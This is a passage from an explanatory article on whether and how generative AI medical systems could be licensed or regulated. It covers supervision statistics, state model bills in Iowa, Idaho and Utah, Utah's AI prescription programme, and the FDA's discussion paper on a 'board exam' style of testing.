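Models already do so well on exams that most of the evidence of their competence would have to come from that supervised period. It would also have to be long. If a system makes no serious errors in n reviewed cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (at 95% confidence, from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p). To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, clinicians would have to check about 3,000 cases and find none. They would need a separate set of cases for each task in the licence if success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. Supervisors don't check this many cases for a resident,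 but they can question the resident's reasoning, and the resident will treat far fewer patients than the model.

A licence would also have to apply to a particular version of the system, and the licensing board would have to watch for sudden changes, since a company can replace the underlying model overnight. In RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI*, Chevon Rariy, a member of an FDA advisory committee, praises a similar proposal by Patel and Blumenthal. She describes generative AI as evolving and producing new information "the more it is used". Her description fits residents better than it fits most chatbots, whose parameters don't change with use unless the developer retrains them. The board therefore could not count on a system improving with experience.

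Suspending a model's licence would also be harder than suspending a doctor's. When a board suspends a doctor, that doctor's patients have to find another, but suspending a widely used model could remove the only source of care at many rural clinics on the same day.

### How states and the FDA have responded

The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) for states that want to license AI. The bill presents its plan as the same path of supervised practice that nurse practitioners and physician assistants followed. The comparison supports introducing AI in stages, but people in those professions had trained with patients.

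Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that a lobbyist for independent physicians in Iowa objected to the plan because nobody with medical training would act as a safety check. The bills in Iowa and Idaho did not pass, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

The Cicero Institute published a new version of its *AI Clinical Services Act* on 25 September 2026. It offers a two-year provisional licence, and a full one once the AI system performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". According to Nonalgorithmic, if the state doesn't decide within 90 days, the company automatically gets the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. By contrast, a medical resident whom nobody has assessed stays under supervision. The August version (Cicero Institute, 2026) also required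 a two-thirds vote of the licensing board for any rule that restricts what AI may do.

Since January, a company called Doctronic has used AI to renew certain prescriptions in Utah, under an agreement that relaxes the usual rules. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) explains that physicians first review every decision before it goes to a pharmacy, and in a second phase would review decisions only afterwards. This resembles how a resident gains independence, since it covers one fairly narrow task and relaxes supervision in steps.

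The dispute in Utah is largely about who decides when to trust the system. In a residency, senior doctors decide when to trust a trainee, after watching the trainee work. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news, and most of its members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme. The state refused, saying that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch and that physicians were still checking every refill. The programme's own oversight board consists of five AI specialists and no doctors, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Bressman told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human".

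In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the American Medical Association (AMA) opposes licensing AI as a physician. The AMA supports risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI.

The FDA's discussion paper draws on medical training but doesn't propose a licence. A manufacturer would first test its finished product in something like a board exam, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the ten areas the tests would cover, including recognising emergencies, asking follow-up questions, expressing uncertainty, and giving consistent answers when the wording changes. (Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers.) Examiners can largely assume that doctors already have several of these abilities.

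The second stage could use records of real patients, actors trained to play patients, or a trial run that hides the system's advice from the people providing care. The actors could reveal some facts only when asked, as in the test Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose.

The FDA suggests comparing a product with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). A product could meet either standard while making the same mistakes as most doctors.

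The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can reveal problems that no trial anticipated, but it would miss the runner's clot if nobody scanned her leg. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) writes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade for other devices. She also thinks the two testing stages are essentially new names for checks device makers already do.

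Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA could do under current law. Lenz thinks the tests before sale would fit existing processes, while Mondaq expects that the whole approach would almost certainly need new legislation. The FDA's discussion paper also leaves open which AI functions count as medical devices (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026), so it's unclear whether the rules would cover a general chatbot that answers the runner's question.

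The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, which gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington warns that a formal policy could take several months or years.
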